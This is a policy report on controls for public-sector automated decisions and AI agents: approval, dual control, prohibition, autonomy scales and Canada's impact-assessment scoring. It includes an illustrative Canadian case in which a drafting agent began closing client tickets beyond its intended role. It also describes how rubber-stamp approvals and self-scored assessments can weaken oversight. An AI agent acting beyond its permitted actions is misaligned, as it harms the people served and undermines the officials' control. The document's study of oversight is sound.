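# Which autonomous actions by public-sector AI should require dual control, prior approval or outright prohibition

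## What public-sector systems do on their own, and the ways to control it

Governments use software to sort claims, grant permits, stop payments and change records, and some of it does so without anyone reviewing the individual case. Through administrative law and how they organize their offices, governments have to decide which of these actions a system may take alone, which need one person's prior approval, which need two people's approval and which should be prohibited.

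Automated government decisions predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. In 2001, Australia's Parliament amended social security law so that the head of the responsible department could arrange for computer programs to make decisions, according to *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department. The paper counts 46 Acts with a clause of this kind, in fields that include migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Much of the work is routine. The paper's examples of decisions that agencies have automated, or could automate, include registering a business name and approving a low-risk noise certificate for a drone operator. Most of the federal systems apply fixed rules, such as a statutory formula for a rate of payment.

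Agencies have sensible reasons to do this. Benefits and tax law is complex and changes often, staff leave, and a well-designed program treats similar cases the same way and answers almost immediately. The department lists several risks: code that misstates the law, bias learned from old data, rigid criteria where the law requires judgment, and officials who lose the skill of making decisions because they no longer practise it.

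### Decisions, agents and actions

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, that affects a person's rights, duties or entitlements. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, defines the term in nearly the same way. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing a benefit application, approving a drug for sale and launching an investigation into someone's conduct.

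Australian law might not treat that investigation as a decision. Since a 1990 High Court judgment, Australian courts have generally used the word only for something final or operative that determines the matter, not for conclusions reached along the way. The Attorney-General's Department therefore uses a wider term, "administrative action", and gives the exercise of a power to investigate as an example. Opening a fraud inquiry can therefore count as a decision in one country but not in another, even though it affects the person under inquiry in the same way.

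An automated decision is an administrative decision that takes effect without a person judging the individual case, whatever kind of software is used. The department gives two hypothetical payment schemes as examples. In one, the law grants a payment to anyone over 18, and a program reads the applicant's age from an identity document and pays. In the other, the law grants a payment for a charitable purpose, and a program trained on past decisions infers whether the new application qualifies. Both would be automated decisions, though a clerk could check the age rule in a minute and might struggle to explain the second program's result.

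Canada's Directive has a different scope, which can confuse readers comparing the two countries' documents. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment, so it applies even to a program that only summarizes a file for the officer deciding on eligibility. Yet the Government of Canada's guide on scope excludes software that applies a plain statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. A program that rejects underage applicants without human involvement could therefore fall outside the Directive.

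Some decisions also fall between human and automated. The Attorney-General's Department describes cases in which a computer recommends an outcome and an official signs it with little or no analysis of their own. Although a human formally makes these decisions, the department accepts that some automation of this kind influences the result so heavily that it may need the same safeguards as a program that decides alone.

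An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a sequence of steps in other computer systems to reach a goal. While a chatbot can tell an official what to do about an incomplete claim, an agent can look up the claim, write to the claimant and alter the record. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines agents more by this ability to act than by the quality of what they write.

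Actions can also be favourable or adverse. A favourable action gives the person what they asked for, or more. An adverse action refuses, reduces, suspends or reclaims something, or exposes a person to investigation or penalty. Most actions are easy to place in one group, but some are not. iTnews, an Australian technology publication, reported on a tool that has classified older people for aged-care funding since November 2025, using data that human assessors collect. Many people who asked for a fresh assessment because their health had worsened were given less support, and the assessors could not override the result. By the time of that report, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. Because each classification still awarded some support, a crude log might record it as an approval even when it reduced the person's support.

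### Deciding and carrying out

A decision usually involves at least two steps, and an office can automate either without the other.

A public office can automate a decision, the action that follows it, or both. An officer may refuse a claim and leave software to send the letter and close the file. Or a program may work out that a claimant no longer qualifies, and a clerk then stops the payment by hand. If the program also stops the payment, the whole process is automated, and the first person to notice an error may well be the claimant.

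The gap between the two steps matters because things nobody decided can happen to people in it. The Government of Canada's guide on agents gives an illustrative case. A department sets up an agent to draft replies to the public and route their cases, and intends it to do no more than draft. During a surge in demand, the agent starts triggering ticket closures after drafting replies, because certain reply and routing steps in the ticketing software mark a case as resolved unless someone has blocked that setting. Some clients get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

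No official chose to end those cases, and nobody had asked the agent to judge whether they were finished. A rule that only a human may *decide* to close a case would have been hard to apply, because there was no identifiable decision. In the version of the story that the guide recommends, the limits apply to actions. The agent cannot send a final reply or change a ticket's status, and any attempt to do either pauses the agent and alerts the team.

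### Eight things a benefits office's system can do

An imaginary benefits office, which pays income support to people who qualify, illustrates the differences. Its system can read claims, write to claimants, and access the payment records and the settings that govern how the office calculates entitlement. The system can do eight things.

| Action | What changes | Favourable or adverse |
|---|---|---|
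| Send a reminder | A message reaches the claimant | Neither |
| Request a missing document | The claimant has something to supply, usually by a date | Neither in itself |
| Approve a claim | The claimant gains an entitlement, and payments start | Favourable |
| Refuse a claim | The claimant gets nothing unless they appeal or apply again | Adverse |
| Suspend a payment | Money that the claimant was receiving stops | Adverse |
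| Raise a debt and recover it | The claimant owes the office money, and the office takes it | Adverse |
| Refer someone for fraud investigation | Investigators receive the person's name and file | Adverse |
| Change a rule applied to every claim | Later claims come out differently | Either, depending on the rule |

A reminder is not an administrative decision under any definition, because it does not change the claimant's entitlement. A request for a document is usually just as harmless, but it can be the first step in refusing a claim if it sets a deadline and the system refuses any claim whose deadline has passed.

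Raising and recovering a debt involves a decision followed by an action. The office first concludes from the facts and the law that the person was overpaid, then takes the money back, perhaps by deducting some of it from later payments. It could give the finding to an official and the collection to software, or the reverse.

Changing a rule differs from the other actions because it names no claimant and so hardly resembles a decision about a person. Suppose the system, or an official using it, edits a setting so that a one-off payment from a relative counts as regular income. Every claim that month still gets its own calculation and letter, so each refusal looks like a separate decision, although all of them result from the one edit. If the edit conflicts with the statute, the office has made the same legal error in every case the edit affected.

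### Four controls, from the loosest to the strictest

The office can let the system act and rely on after-the-fact review, meaning checking, appeal or audit once the action has taken effect. This keeps a mistake from becoming permanent, but the claimant has to live with it until somebody corrects it. The harm in the meantime can be serious. The Attorney-General's Department concedes that Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated welfare debt scheme, did considerable harm before complaints and courts could stop it.

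Prior approval requires an authorised person or body to agree before an action takes effect, or before the office switches the system on. It can stop a wrong action before it affects anyone. But when it applies case by case, an official must spend time reviewing every case while the claimant waits, including the many cases the system got right.

Under dual control, two people must separately confirm an action before it takes effect. Officials also call this the four-eyes principle or the two-person rule. It prevents one careless, hurried or dishonest official from letting a bad action through alone. It takes roughly twice the labour, plus any time spent finding a second person who is free and knows the work.

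Prohibition bars the system from taking a given action at all, or from taking it without a human decision. This prevents the errors the system would make by taking that action unattended, but the office loses the speed and consistency that led it to automate, because the cases go back to staff, who also make mistakes.

The milder form of prohibition is close to prior approval, and the two can look identical on an official's screen, but they differ in who is supposed to make the judgment. Prior approval lets the system prepare a refusal for the official to agree to, whereas a ban on refusing without a human decision requires the official to reach the refusal themselves. A public body can also use different controls for different actions. The benefits office could let its system send reminders freely, require a signature before it suspends a payment, and bar it from changing the rules.

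### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The Canadian government published a guide on agents (software that takes actions) in May 2026. On 4 June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian government on technology, announced an addition on agents to its technical standard for AI. Both documents are written on the assumption that departments will use agents, and call for human oversight of what the agents do.

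Australia also plans to regulate the decisions themselves. On 20 July 2026, the government set out five priorities for AI safety, according to MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026). The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* includes a framework for improving how the law controls automated decisions in federal agencies, and gives the Attorney-General the lead on it. The framework aims for fairness, accuracy and transparency, but the announcement does not indicate which actions would be left to machines.

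Reform has been slow. The royal commission on Robodebt called for consistent legislation in 2023, and a public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own mandatory framework, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). According to a news article on her website (2026), the government was unlikely to support it, and a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations on the official version were continuing.

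Plans to automate government decisions are going ahead before the framework is in place. iTnews reported in its coverage of the July announcement that a bill to reform the national disability insurance scheme would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The term goes well beyond calculating a rate of payment. It covers the exercise of discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes, or to judge whether a vague standard is met, in an individual case. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that an automated decision under the scheme would be harder to review.

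Outsiders have trouble finding out what agencies have already automated. In research published in January 2026, which iTnews also described, the country's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so, but not clearly. This should partly change on 10 December 2026. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) explains that government agencies and larger companies must from then on state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their programs make alone using personal information, and for which kinds a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision.

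## Scales for describing how autonomous a system is

A system's degree of autonomy is how much of a task it completes before a person must act, or can act, to change the result. Two offices may both report that they use AI to process claims, even though in one an official reads every file and in the other nobody opens a file until a claimant complains. Researchers have devised scales to distinguish such cases, and some organizations now use them to decide how closely to supervise a system.

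### From undersea vehicles to offices

The best-known scale comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how a human operator and a computer could share remote control of an undersea vehicle, and sets out ten levels of automation. At level one, the human does everything. At level five, in the wording engineers usually quote, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level ten, it acts on its own and ignores the human.

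Levels five and six differ in what happens when an official does nothing. If the system recommends stopping a payment and nobody reads the recommendation because the office has a backlog, the payment continues at level five and stops at level six.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. One weakness of a single scale is that it assumes the same split between human and machine for the whole job. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice, each of which can have its own level.

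In the imaginary benefits office, software collects a claimant's earnings from the tax authority and compares them with the declared income. An official decides whether to suspend the payment, and software carries out any suspension. Three of the four stages are highly automated, but the third, the decision, is hardly automated at all. The Australian aged-care tool worked in nearly the opposite way. Human assessors gathered the information, and software chose a classification that they could not override. Both systems might be rated halfway up a single scale, although only the benefits official could have prevented a bad result.

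Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the work left to people. An official who used to interview claimants may now spend the day checking summaries of interviews, which takes different skills.

### What remains for the user to do

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the role the user keeps. To show that the level is a design choice, they imagine asking one agent, with the same model and tools, at each level to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

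When the user is an *operator*, the agent waits for instructions. The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report the user has opened. When the user is a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, does some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any point.

A *consultant* has less control. The agent leads and asks for advice on which literature to explore. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission, for instance to log in to a database or to settle the format of the report. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

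Feng and colleagues think the operator role suits high-stakes work that demands expertise, and the approver role suits tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. Public offices often give approvers high-stakes decisions too. For example, an official who signs benefit refusals prepared by a program is an approver, and a refusal can leave someone unable to pay rent.

The scheme also needs an addition before a public body can use it. It defines a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An agent that needs sign-off from a second program would therefore be rated at the approver level even with no human involved. The claimant, who has the most at stake, has no role at any level unless they are the user.

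The Government of Canada's guide describes four levels of agent autonomy, using the example of scheduling a meeting. An *assistive* system suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations. A *semi-autonomous* system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. A system with *high autonomy*, when told to arrange a meeting with three named colleagues next week, books it, logs what it did and tells the user. A system with *adaptive autonomy* also watches for changes in people's availability, proposes or books a new time within set limits, and passes exceptions to a person.

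The example is easy to follow, but the top level mixes skill with independence. A system that notices a scheduling clash and proposes a new time counts as level four, although it leaves more to the user than the level-three system, which books a time without asking. An office would need to determine separately who must approve which actions.

### Autonomy and agency

The risk from an autonomous system depends on what it can do as well as on whether someone approves its actions. An unsupervised program with access to a bank account is more worrying than an unsupervised calculator. Feng and colleagues therefore separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in software depends largely on the available tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), from fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute for software, turns this distinction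 into two scales, with examples from public administration. It adapts the five user roles for autonomy and adds five levels of agency, defined by what a system can perceive and affect.

| Level | Autonomy: what the human does | Agency: what the system can touch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: commands each sub-task, such as finding and summarising the rules on a topic | Only the text supplied to it, which it can summarise or use for a draft |
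| 2 | Collaborator: works back and forth with the agent, for example editing its draft of a permit assessment | Safe local tools with no outside access, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form |
| 3 | Consultant: confirms the direction of a plan that the agent leads, such as which statutes to examine first | Outside sources that it can read but not change, such as a case-law database |
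| 4 | Approver: signs off before consequential actions, such as writing a finished case file to the record | Outside records, through changes that are cheap to undo, such as a pending note that a caseworker can amend |
| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene, for example by reviewing the exceptions that automatic checks flag | Official records, final submissions and payments, where undoing a change is costly and may take an appeal |

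The rows do not describe single systems. In the first row, the official is an operator, but an agent that looks up rules needs more than level-one agency because level one excludes retrieval. The labels also differ slightly from their source. Safin and Balta's observer can intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off-switch, so two public bodies could both report "level 5" and mean different things.

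Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action. A manager's signature determines who is responsible for a payment but does not make the money easier to recover. Requiring a signature therefore cannot lower a system's agency, though it does lower its autonomy.

A system can rate high on one scale and low on the other. An agent that updates records and sends formal notices, with an official triggering each step, has high agency but low autonomy. The authors consider this design workable even under strict legal requirements. They say the same of an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings on an internal dashboard, because it cannot alter any official record. The hardest design to deploy rates high on both scales, such as an agent that completes a whole procurement process and writes to official records at every step without anyone's sign-off.

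The ranking is based on the argument that having fewer people involved leaves fewer chances to correct an error, so a system that works alone should be given less capacity to do damage. The paper sketches curves joining designs that are equally workable, but it claims no formal relationship and leaves measurement to future research. The curves can help an office think about this trade-off, but they don't show where to set the limit.

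An office can move a system along either axis. Handing a sub-task from a person to another agent raises autonomy. To lower autonomy, the office can add a *checkpoint*, where the agent pauses in every case, or an *escalation* rule, under which the agent pauses when it judges that a case is beyond it. Escalation saves labour but depends on the agent recognising its own errors, so the agent won't pause when it is confident but wrong. To lower agency, the office can remove a tool or restrict what the tool accepts. It can also use what the authors call *write staging*, where the agent writes to a draft that somebody must commit before it becomes the official record.

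One of their two worked examples shows how hard it can be to classify a system. A public-sector organization receives a stream of documents, emails and receipts, and an agent summarises each one and emails it to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but left that checkpoint out of the working system once the sorting was accurate enough. Only items with low confidence scores now go to an expert. The designers also rated sending the emails as reversible, partly because recipients can correct mistakes.

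However, a sent email can't be unsent. The rating treats a misdirected email as reversible because it assumes the wrong recipient will notice the error and forward it, but by then that person may have read someone's private documents. The designers excluded human checking when they assessed the system's autonomy, then relied on it when they assessed its agency. This may have been reasonable for routing mail, but an office could use the same reasoning to call almost any action reversible as long as someone might complain.

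### What a system can do and what it may do

A system's skill is also different from its permission to act. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, ExxonMobil, grades the two separately. They compare the system to an employee who is able to do a task alone but must still ask first.

The capability scale runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when called, through C3, a "junior operator" that completes tasks people define, to C5, which could run an entire operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1 people call the system for each bounded task, at A2 it only advises, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits without approving the steps, and at A5 they set only the policy. A company using these scales first assesses the system's capability, which limits how much permission the system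 can have. It then considers the harm the system could do, whether staff could reverse it and who would answer for it, and chooses a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

Two of the company's systems operate one level below their ceiling. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this without step-by-step supervision, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out some tasks itself, but the company limits it to advice because a sizing mistake cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well. The cases show that a large organization can apply the method, but not that the method reduces errors. The authors leave a wider evaluation to future work.

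*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation, with levels from observing only to acting within fixed limits. The highest level also lets an agent delegate authority to subordinate agents. A public body that approves one agent at that level may end up with several acting on its behalf.

Separating skill from permission is useful to a public office mainly because better software is then not automatically given more freedom. Safin and Balta argue that a stronger model can make it safe to drop an approval step because it makes fewer errors. That may be true for sorting mail, but where the law reserves a decision to an official, as they acknowledge it sometimes does, the model's accuracy does not change who may decide.

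### The eight actions on the two axes

A benefits office can choose a different level of autonomy for each class of task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this approach and defines a level by the rights a system exercises with no human involved at the moment of action. The table applies this to the imaginary office's eight actions, using Safin and Balta's levels. The action determines the agency level in each row, but the autonomy level describes only one possible setup, and the office could choose another.

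| Action | Agency | Autonomy in this office |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 4: a second message can correct it | 5: the system sends it, and staff watch the totals |
| Request a missing document | 4: staff can withdraw the request or extend the deadline | 5: the system sends it, and staff watch the totals |
| Approve a claim | 5: it creates an entitlement and starts payments | 5: the system approves, and staff review flagged cases |
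| Refuse a claim | 5: reversal may take an appeal | 4: an official signs each refusal |
| Suspend a payment | 5: restarting it does not undo missed bills | 4: an official signs each suspension |
| Raise a debt and recover it | 5: it changes the record and takes money | 4: an official signs before recovery starts |
| Refer someone for fraud investigation | 4 or 5: staff can withdraw the file, but investigators have read it | 2: an official and the system draft the referral together |
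| Change a rule applied to every claim | 4 or 5: the setting is easy to restore, but the decisions made under it are not | 1: an official orders the exact change |

The agency scale places a reminder and a refusal at different levels, but it puts approving a claim and recovering a debt at the same level because both are hard to undo. It does not account for which of them harms the claimant. It also does not specify whether the difficulty of undoing an action is judged from the official's position or the claimant's. An official may be able to restart a suspended payment with one click while the claimant still owes rent.

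The last and most awkward row is Safin and Balta's other worked example, a tool that matches applicants with public funding programmes. An agent turns each programme's written criteria into executable rules and saves them to a database, and no person signs off on the individual rules. Safin and Balta rate this as level-four agency, which is easy to undo, but later describe the design problem as the risk of "irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions are partly true, because an official can correct a rule in a minute but may never find the applicants who saw a wrong result and did not apply. The scale does not count how many people an action reaches, so it can give the same rating to a pending note on one file and a rule for every file.

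All eight actions have an agency level of four or five because each one changes something outside the system. The lower levels cover preparatory work, which can still settle a case. For example, a program that summarises a disability claim has the lowest possible agency, but if it omits the doctor's letter, an official who reads only the summary may refuse the claim. Zheng and colleagues note that a system limited to advice can still indirectly degrade human decisions.

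### When the label differs from the practice

All these scales describe how a system is designed to be used. In the office's table, a refusal has autonomy level four because an official signs it. If officials sign every refusal the system prepares, the system is deciding the claims, even though the table still lists level four. The Government of Canada guide uses the term "automation drift" for one form of this, in which teams using a system meant only to support decisions start to treat its rankings or summaries as the decisions themselves. Workload pressure encourages this drift, which can happen without anyone changing the system's settings.

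Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at the approver level, and point out that an agent whose actions need only one simple approval from a user is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors give this concern some support. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the European Union's highest court treated a credit score as a decision in its own right when a lender relies heavily on it.

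The more control a role gives people on paper, the more it depends on them knowing how to use it. A collaborator who does not know when to step in, for example, is closer to an observer. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites research by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

Agencies may also have a reason to choose a label that understates a system's autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to help set an agent's risk tier, with stricter governance at higher autonomy. This is sensible if the levels are accurate, but an agency that grades its own system can avoid some of the stricter requirements by adding an approval button without giving anyone time to read the files. Labels for a system's agency can also mislead unintentionally, as with the drafting agent in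 the Canadian guide that ended up closing tickets.

### Measuring autonomy in use

An agency can start to measure how much its officials really decide by calculating the override rate, which is the share of the system's recommendations that they change. Suppose the benefits office's system recommends 1,000 refusals in a month and officials change five. The override rate is 0.5%, which could mean that the software is nearly always right or that officials accept its recommendations even when they are wrong.

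To tell the difference, the office needs an independent estimate of the errors. The Government of Canada guide suggests that human experts occasionally do an agent's tasks themselves for comparison. The benefits office could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of 200 of those cases again without seeing the recommendations. If they find that 16 of the recommended refusals were wrong, the full thousand probably contains about 80 errors, of which the officials caught at most five. The office should calculate these figures separately for each kind of action, since thousands of uncontroversial approvals could hide a problem with refusals.

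Time per case helps to explain the override rate. An official who signs 400 refusals in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, the official cannot have read most of those files carefully. The average can also hide rushed decisions, because an official may spend half an hour on each of a few difficult cases and two seconds on each of the rest. The office therefore needs to look at the spread as well.

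Neither figure means much unless the official has the power to change the result. The aged-care assessors could not alter the classification, however long they studied a case. Officials who do have that power may still find it hard to use, because agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires a written justification and a supervisor's consent, or because the screen shows the recommendation without the evidence behind it. The office can test this by asking officials to reverse some trial cases and recording how long they take and how many give up.

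When the system acts first and staff only monitor it, there are no individual approvals to count. The Government of Canada guide lists measures that fit this arrangement better, including how long staff take to pause an agent, how long they take to fix a problem and how many cases the problem affected in the meantime.

Feng and colleagues propose a laboratory test called an *assisted evaluation*. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a user gives it progressively more help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. The test can show how much help an agent needs, but it fits poorly with their definition of autonomy as a design choice, because a capable agent whose developers make it ask permission at every step might pass alone and receive the highest level. The test also cannot show what a tired official does with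 the four-hundredth case of the day, so the office would still need its own records.

The same authors suggest that an outside body, possibly a government agency, should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to submit the agent for testing, along with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. The certificate would cover only the tools and surroundings the body had examined, so an office that gave a certified agent new access to its payment records would need to have the certificate renewed.

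## Sorting actions by what they can do to people

A city's housing office might run two programs. One texts tenants the day before their rent is due, and no staff member looks at the messages. The other finds tenants who are three months behind, fills in an eviction application and waits for an official to click "send". Autonomy alone should not determine how strictly the office controls each program. The eviction program is less autonomous, because an official must approve each application, but it needs stricter control. A stray text message will at worst annoy someone, while a family could lose its home because the program overlooked a payment and an official with 60 applications to send that morning did not check.

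The degree of autonomy affects how likely staff are to catch an error. The error's effect on people depends on the action, so an office also has to sort its actions by their effects.

### Six properties of an action

Severity is how much worse off a wrong action leaves the person. It depends on the person's circumstances as well as the amount of money involved. A household with savings can wait six weeks for a missing $400, but one that lives from payment to payment may fall behind on the rent. An office that pays means-tested benefits should assume that a household lives from payment to payment unless it knows otherwise.

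Reversibility is how completely and how quickly the office can undo an action's effects, and who bears the burden of undoing them. Suppose the office wrongly takes $1,200 from a claimant and returns it eight months later, after an appeal. The office records a full correction, but the claimant has meanwhile borrowed money at interest and spent days looking for old payslips, and nobody compensates them for the interest or the time.

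Whether an action grants or refuses a claim matters because a wrong refusal harms the claimant, while a wrong approval mostly costs public money. But an action that favours the applicant can still do harm. A claimant who receives too much may have to pay it back after spending it, and some approvals put other people at risk, as when a regulator allows an unsafe drug onto the market.

Actions also differ in how many people one error affects. An official who misreads a rule gets some of their own cases wrong, while a program with the same misreading gets every such case wrong across the country on the same night. The program can still do less harm overall. If officials would get 3% of 100,000 claims wrong and the program gets 2% wrong, it harms 1,000 fewer people. But its 2,000 errors may all fall on one group, such as seasonal workers, and their appeals will arrive together. Errors with a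 shared cause are easier to correct, because staff who find the cause can trace every affected case, provided the office recorded which rule it applied.

The faster a program acts, the further an error spreads before anyone can stop it. If a faulty program suspends 200 payments an hour from six o'clock on Friday evening, and staff notice at nine on Monday morning, it will have suspended 12,600 payments. The office can slow the process without adding a reviewer by giving 14 days' notice before each suspension takes effect. Staff and claimants would then have time to catch the error before anyone missed a payment.

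The last property is whether the person can notice the action and contest it. A claimant notices a stopped payment on payday, but someone flagged for a fraud inquiry may not find out for months. To contest a decision, a person also needs to know the reason for it and have the time and confidence to argue with a government office. Review by appeal depends on all of this. Where people can't see an action, the office has to look for errors itself, for instance by checking a random sample of cases.

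The table applies some of these properties to the imaginary benefits office's eight actions.

| Action | Worst likely effect of an error | What it takes to undo | Whether the person will notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | Confusion or a needless phone call | A second message | Yes |
| Request a missing document | A wasted day, or a refusal if the deadline passes | An extension | Yes, if the letter arrives |
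| Approve a claim | An overpayment that later becomes a debt | Taking the money back | Often only when the office reclaims it |
| Refuse a claim | No income | An appeal or new claim, then back payment | Yes, but they may believe the refusal is correct |
| Suspend a payment | Missed rent within days | Back payment, which does not cover late fees or a lost tenancy | Yes, usually on payday |
| Raise a debt and recover it | Months or years on a reduced income | A refund, often after the claimant has proved the error | Yes, but checking the sum may take old records |
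| Refer someone for fraud investigation | A groundless inquiry, perhaps with payments on hold | Closing the inquiry, though a record may remain | Possibly not for months |
| Change a rule applied to every claim | Any of the above, for thousands of people | Restoring the rule and redoing every affected case | They see their own letter but not the common cause |

These properties are hard to combine into one measure. If an office adds up the marks for each, a low mark for one could hide a very high mark for another. For example, an eviction may be slow, affect only one household and be obvious to the tenant, but it still leaves the tenant without a home.

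### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put an automated decision system into use. The answers add up to a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must apply.

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data the system uses (55 points) and its impact on people (52) are worth the most. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The impact questions cover matters such as effects on rights, health and income, how long the effects last, and whether the department can reverse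 them. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks.

The table shows what each level means and some of what it triggers, according to the directive that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat issued in April 2023.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risk points | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
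| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate the system | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |

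The deputy head is the official in charge of a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. Ministers must therefore approve a level IV system once, before it starts, and an official must make the final decision in every case.

The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials. The 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, still required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV and kept the same two approvers. It also proposed that an assistant deputy minister, one rank below the deputy head, approve systems at levels I and II, and that staff be able to override those systems' decisions. The Secretariat's 2026 description of the questionnaire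 still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

The four levels rank harms as if severity and permanence always rose together, but a temporary harm can be more severe than a permanent one. A two-week suspension of income support seems to fit level II because it is brief and the office can repay every dollar. For a family with no savings, however, it may do more damage than a smaller but permanent cut.

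The directive also assigns one level to a whole system, so the rule on final decisions is the same for approvals and refusals. At level III, an official must make the final decision even when the system would grant the applicant's full request. At level II, the system may refuse people on its own. The rules on explanations do distinguish between approvals and refusals. At the higher levels, the department must give an individual explanation to a client it denies a benefit or service, but need not give one to a successful applicant.

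### How safeguards can remove the human decision

Suppose a department scores its new benefits system at 95 out of 169 risk points. That is 56%, which puts the system at level III, so an official must make each final decision. The department then answers the 41 questions about safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 available points, or 62 points, the scoring rules deduct 15% from the risk score. The score falls to 80.75 points, or 48%, which puts the system at level II. The system may now refuse claims without a human decision, and it no longer needs the deputy head's approval.

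The same thing happens to any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 points. Systems with 129 to 149 points similarly drop from level IV to level III, so they need the deputy head's approval instead of the ministers'. If a department earns the deduction, its system stays at level IV only if it scores at least roughly 90% of all the risk points.

The case for the deduction is reasonable. A system with tested data, a full audit trail and an easy appeal process is less dangerous than the same system without them, and a score that ignored these safeguards would give departments less reason to invest in them. Human review also takes staff time that departments might better spend on testing.

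But the deduction treats different safeguards as interchangeable. Protecting a claimant's data doesn't help someone whose medical evidence the program misread, and an audit trail helps only after the refusal has gone out. A human final decision is meant to catch such errors before they take effect, but the scoring rules don't require the safeguards that earn the deduction to do the same. Consultation with stakeholders is worth 10 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 of the 77 points, or 87%. Some points are also given for measures the directive already requires for every system, such as a way for clients to challenge a decision.

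The threshold makes this worse. A department with 61 safeguard points gets no deduction, while one with 62 gets the full deduction. In the example, a single point, for instance on data quality, could determine whether a person or a program refuses thousands of claims. The Treasury Board could avoid this by letting safeguards reduce the paperwork and expert review, but using the raw score to determine whether a human must make the final decision.

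The weights cause a separate problem. A system with full marks for impact and type of decision, and no other risk points, would score 60 of the 169 points (36%) and land at level II. A system with no points in those two areas and full marks in the other four would score 109 (64%) and land at level III. Real systems are unlikely to score at these extremes, and the project questions do cover matters such as effects on people with disabilities. Still, the level measures the riskiness of an automation project as a whole. Sensitive or messy data is a good reason for privacy checks and testing, but it has little bearing on whether an official should decide each refusal.

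The 2024 draft would have made the written definitions of the levels match this broader approach. It added the type of technology and the sensitivity of the data to definitions that had covered only effects on people and ecosystems. That would make the directive more consistent, but it would also tie the levels less closely to what a decision can do to the person who receives it.

### When departments score themselves

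The department that wants the system answers the assessment questions itself, once at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the result. A team that expects a level III result knows that officials will have to make every final decision, which may cancel most of the savings it promised. The team could get a lower level without lying. If more favourable answers spread over 65 questions removed 11 points, the 95-point system in the example would fall to 84 points and level II without any deduction.

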